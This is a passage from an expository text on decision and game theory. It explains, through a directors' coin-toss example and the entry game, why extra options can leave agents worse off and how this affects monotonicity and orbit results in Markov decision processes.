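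Extra options can leave every member of a composite agent worse off when the members have different goals. For example, suppose two directors of a company toss a coin to decide who picks the next project. If only a safe project is available, each director gets 0.5. Two new projects then become available, and each director values a different one at 0.9 and the other at 0. Whoever wins the toss will pick their favourite, so each director now expects 0.45 before the toss and would prefer to have only the safe project available.

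Each director's options are worth no less than before, but the one who chooses no longer picks what the other would want. We could treat the longer list as giving each director a single option, a coin toss between 0.9 and 0. This fits the definition of an option as what a course of action leads to, but the new set then lacks the safe project, so monotonicity doesn't apply. A binding agreement to pick the safe project whoever wins the toss would restore it to the set. If the directors can make that agreement at no cost, the new projects don't leave them worse off.

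### When others react

An extra option can hurt even an agent that chooses perfectly, because other people may expect the agent to use it. A standard example is the entry game, in which a firm that has a market to itself faces a possible competitor. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Extensive games*, describe an incumbent that most wants the competitor to stay out but would rather cooperate than start a price war if the competitor enters. The textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* says the challenger could also be a politician competing to lead a party or an animal competing for a mate.

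Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

| Outcome | Incumbent | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger stays out | 2 | 0 |
| Challenger enters and incumbent accommodates it | 1 | 1 |
| Challenger enters and incumbent fights | 0 | −1 |

If the incumbent can only fight, the challenger would lose 1 by entering, so it stays out and the incumbent earns 2. If the incumbent can also accommodate, it will do so once the challenger has entered, because accommodating earns it 1 and fighting earns it nothing. The challenger can predict this, so it enters, and the incumbent earns 1 instead of 2.

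The incumbent could threaten to fight, but the challenger would have no reason to believe it. In an example from *Game Theory*, another textbook chapter, Coke would earn 50 by colluding with Pepsi after Pepsi enters and 45 by fighting. Pepsi earns 40 if it enters and Coke colludes, and nothing if it stays out, so it ignores the threat and enters.

If we describe the incumbent's options by its actions, "fight any challenger that enters" is available in both versions of the game, but its payoff depends on whether the incumbent could do something else. The payoff is 2 when fighting is the only possible response, and 0 when the challenger has entered expecting to be accommodated. If we describe options by their outcomes, the incumbent no longer has the option of keeping the market, so option monotonicity is true but doesn't apply. The incumbent still earns less.

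The incumbent would benefit from being able to give up the new option publicly before the challenger decides, as an army burns the bridges behind it to convince the enemy that it won't retreat. If the incumbent can do this for free, it can earn 2 again, and it would pay up to 1 for the ability. Privately deciding never to accommodate wouldn't work, because the challenger couldn't see the decision. Free disposal here therefore requires the incumbent to be able to remove the option permanently and in view of the challenger, not just ignore it.

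The extra option harms the incumbent only when having it makes the challenger more confident that the incumbent has it. Suppose the challenger can't observe whether the option exists and believes there is a probability q that the incumbent can accommodate. If q is above 1/2, the challenger enters, and the incumbent earns 1 if it can accommodate and 0 if it can't. If q is below 1/2, the challenger stays out and the incumbent earns 2 either way. So for any fixed q, having the option is never worse.

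Reactions like this are also a problem for the orbit results. In a Markov decision process, the environment responds to an action in the same way whatever the agent's goal is, but the challenger's decision depends on what it thinks the incumbent wants. Suppose the incumbent's goal assigns rewards of 2, 1 and 0, in any order, to keeping the market, sharing it and having a price war, and the challenger knows the order. The challenger enters if the incumbent prefers sharing to a price war, and otherwise stays out. Being able to accommodate then makes the incumbent better off under two of the six goals, worse off under one, and no different under the other three. In a fixed environment where the same ability replaced keeping the market with a free choice between sharing and a price war, the incumbent would be better off under four goals and worse off under two. With a challenger that reacts,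 the extra option still helps under more goals than it hurts, but the theorems about optimal policies can't guarantee this, because swapping two of the incumbent's rewards can also change what the challenger does.
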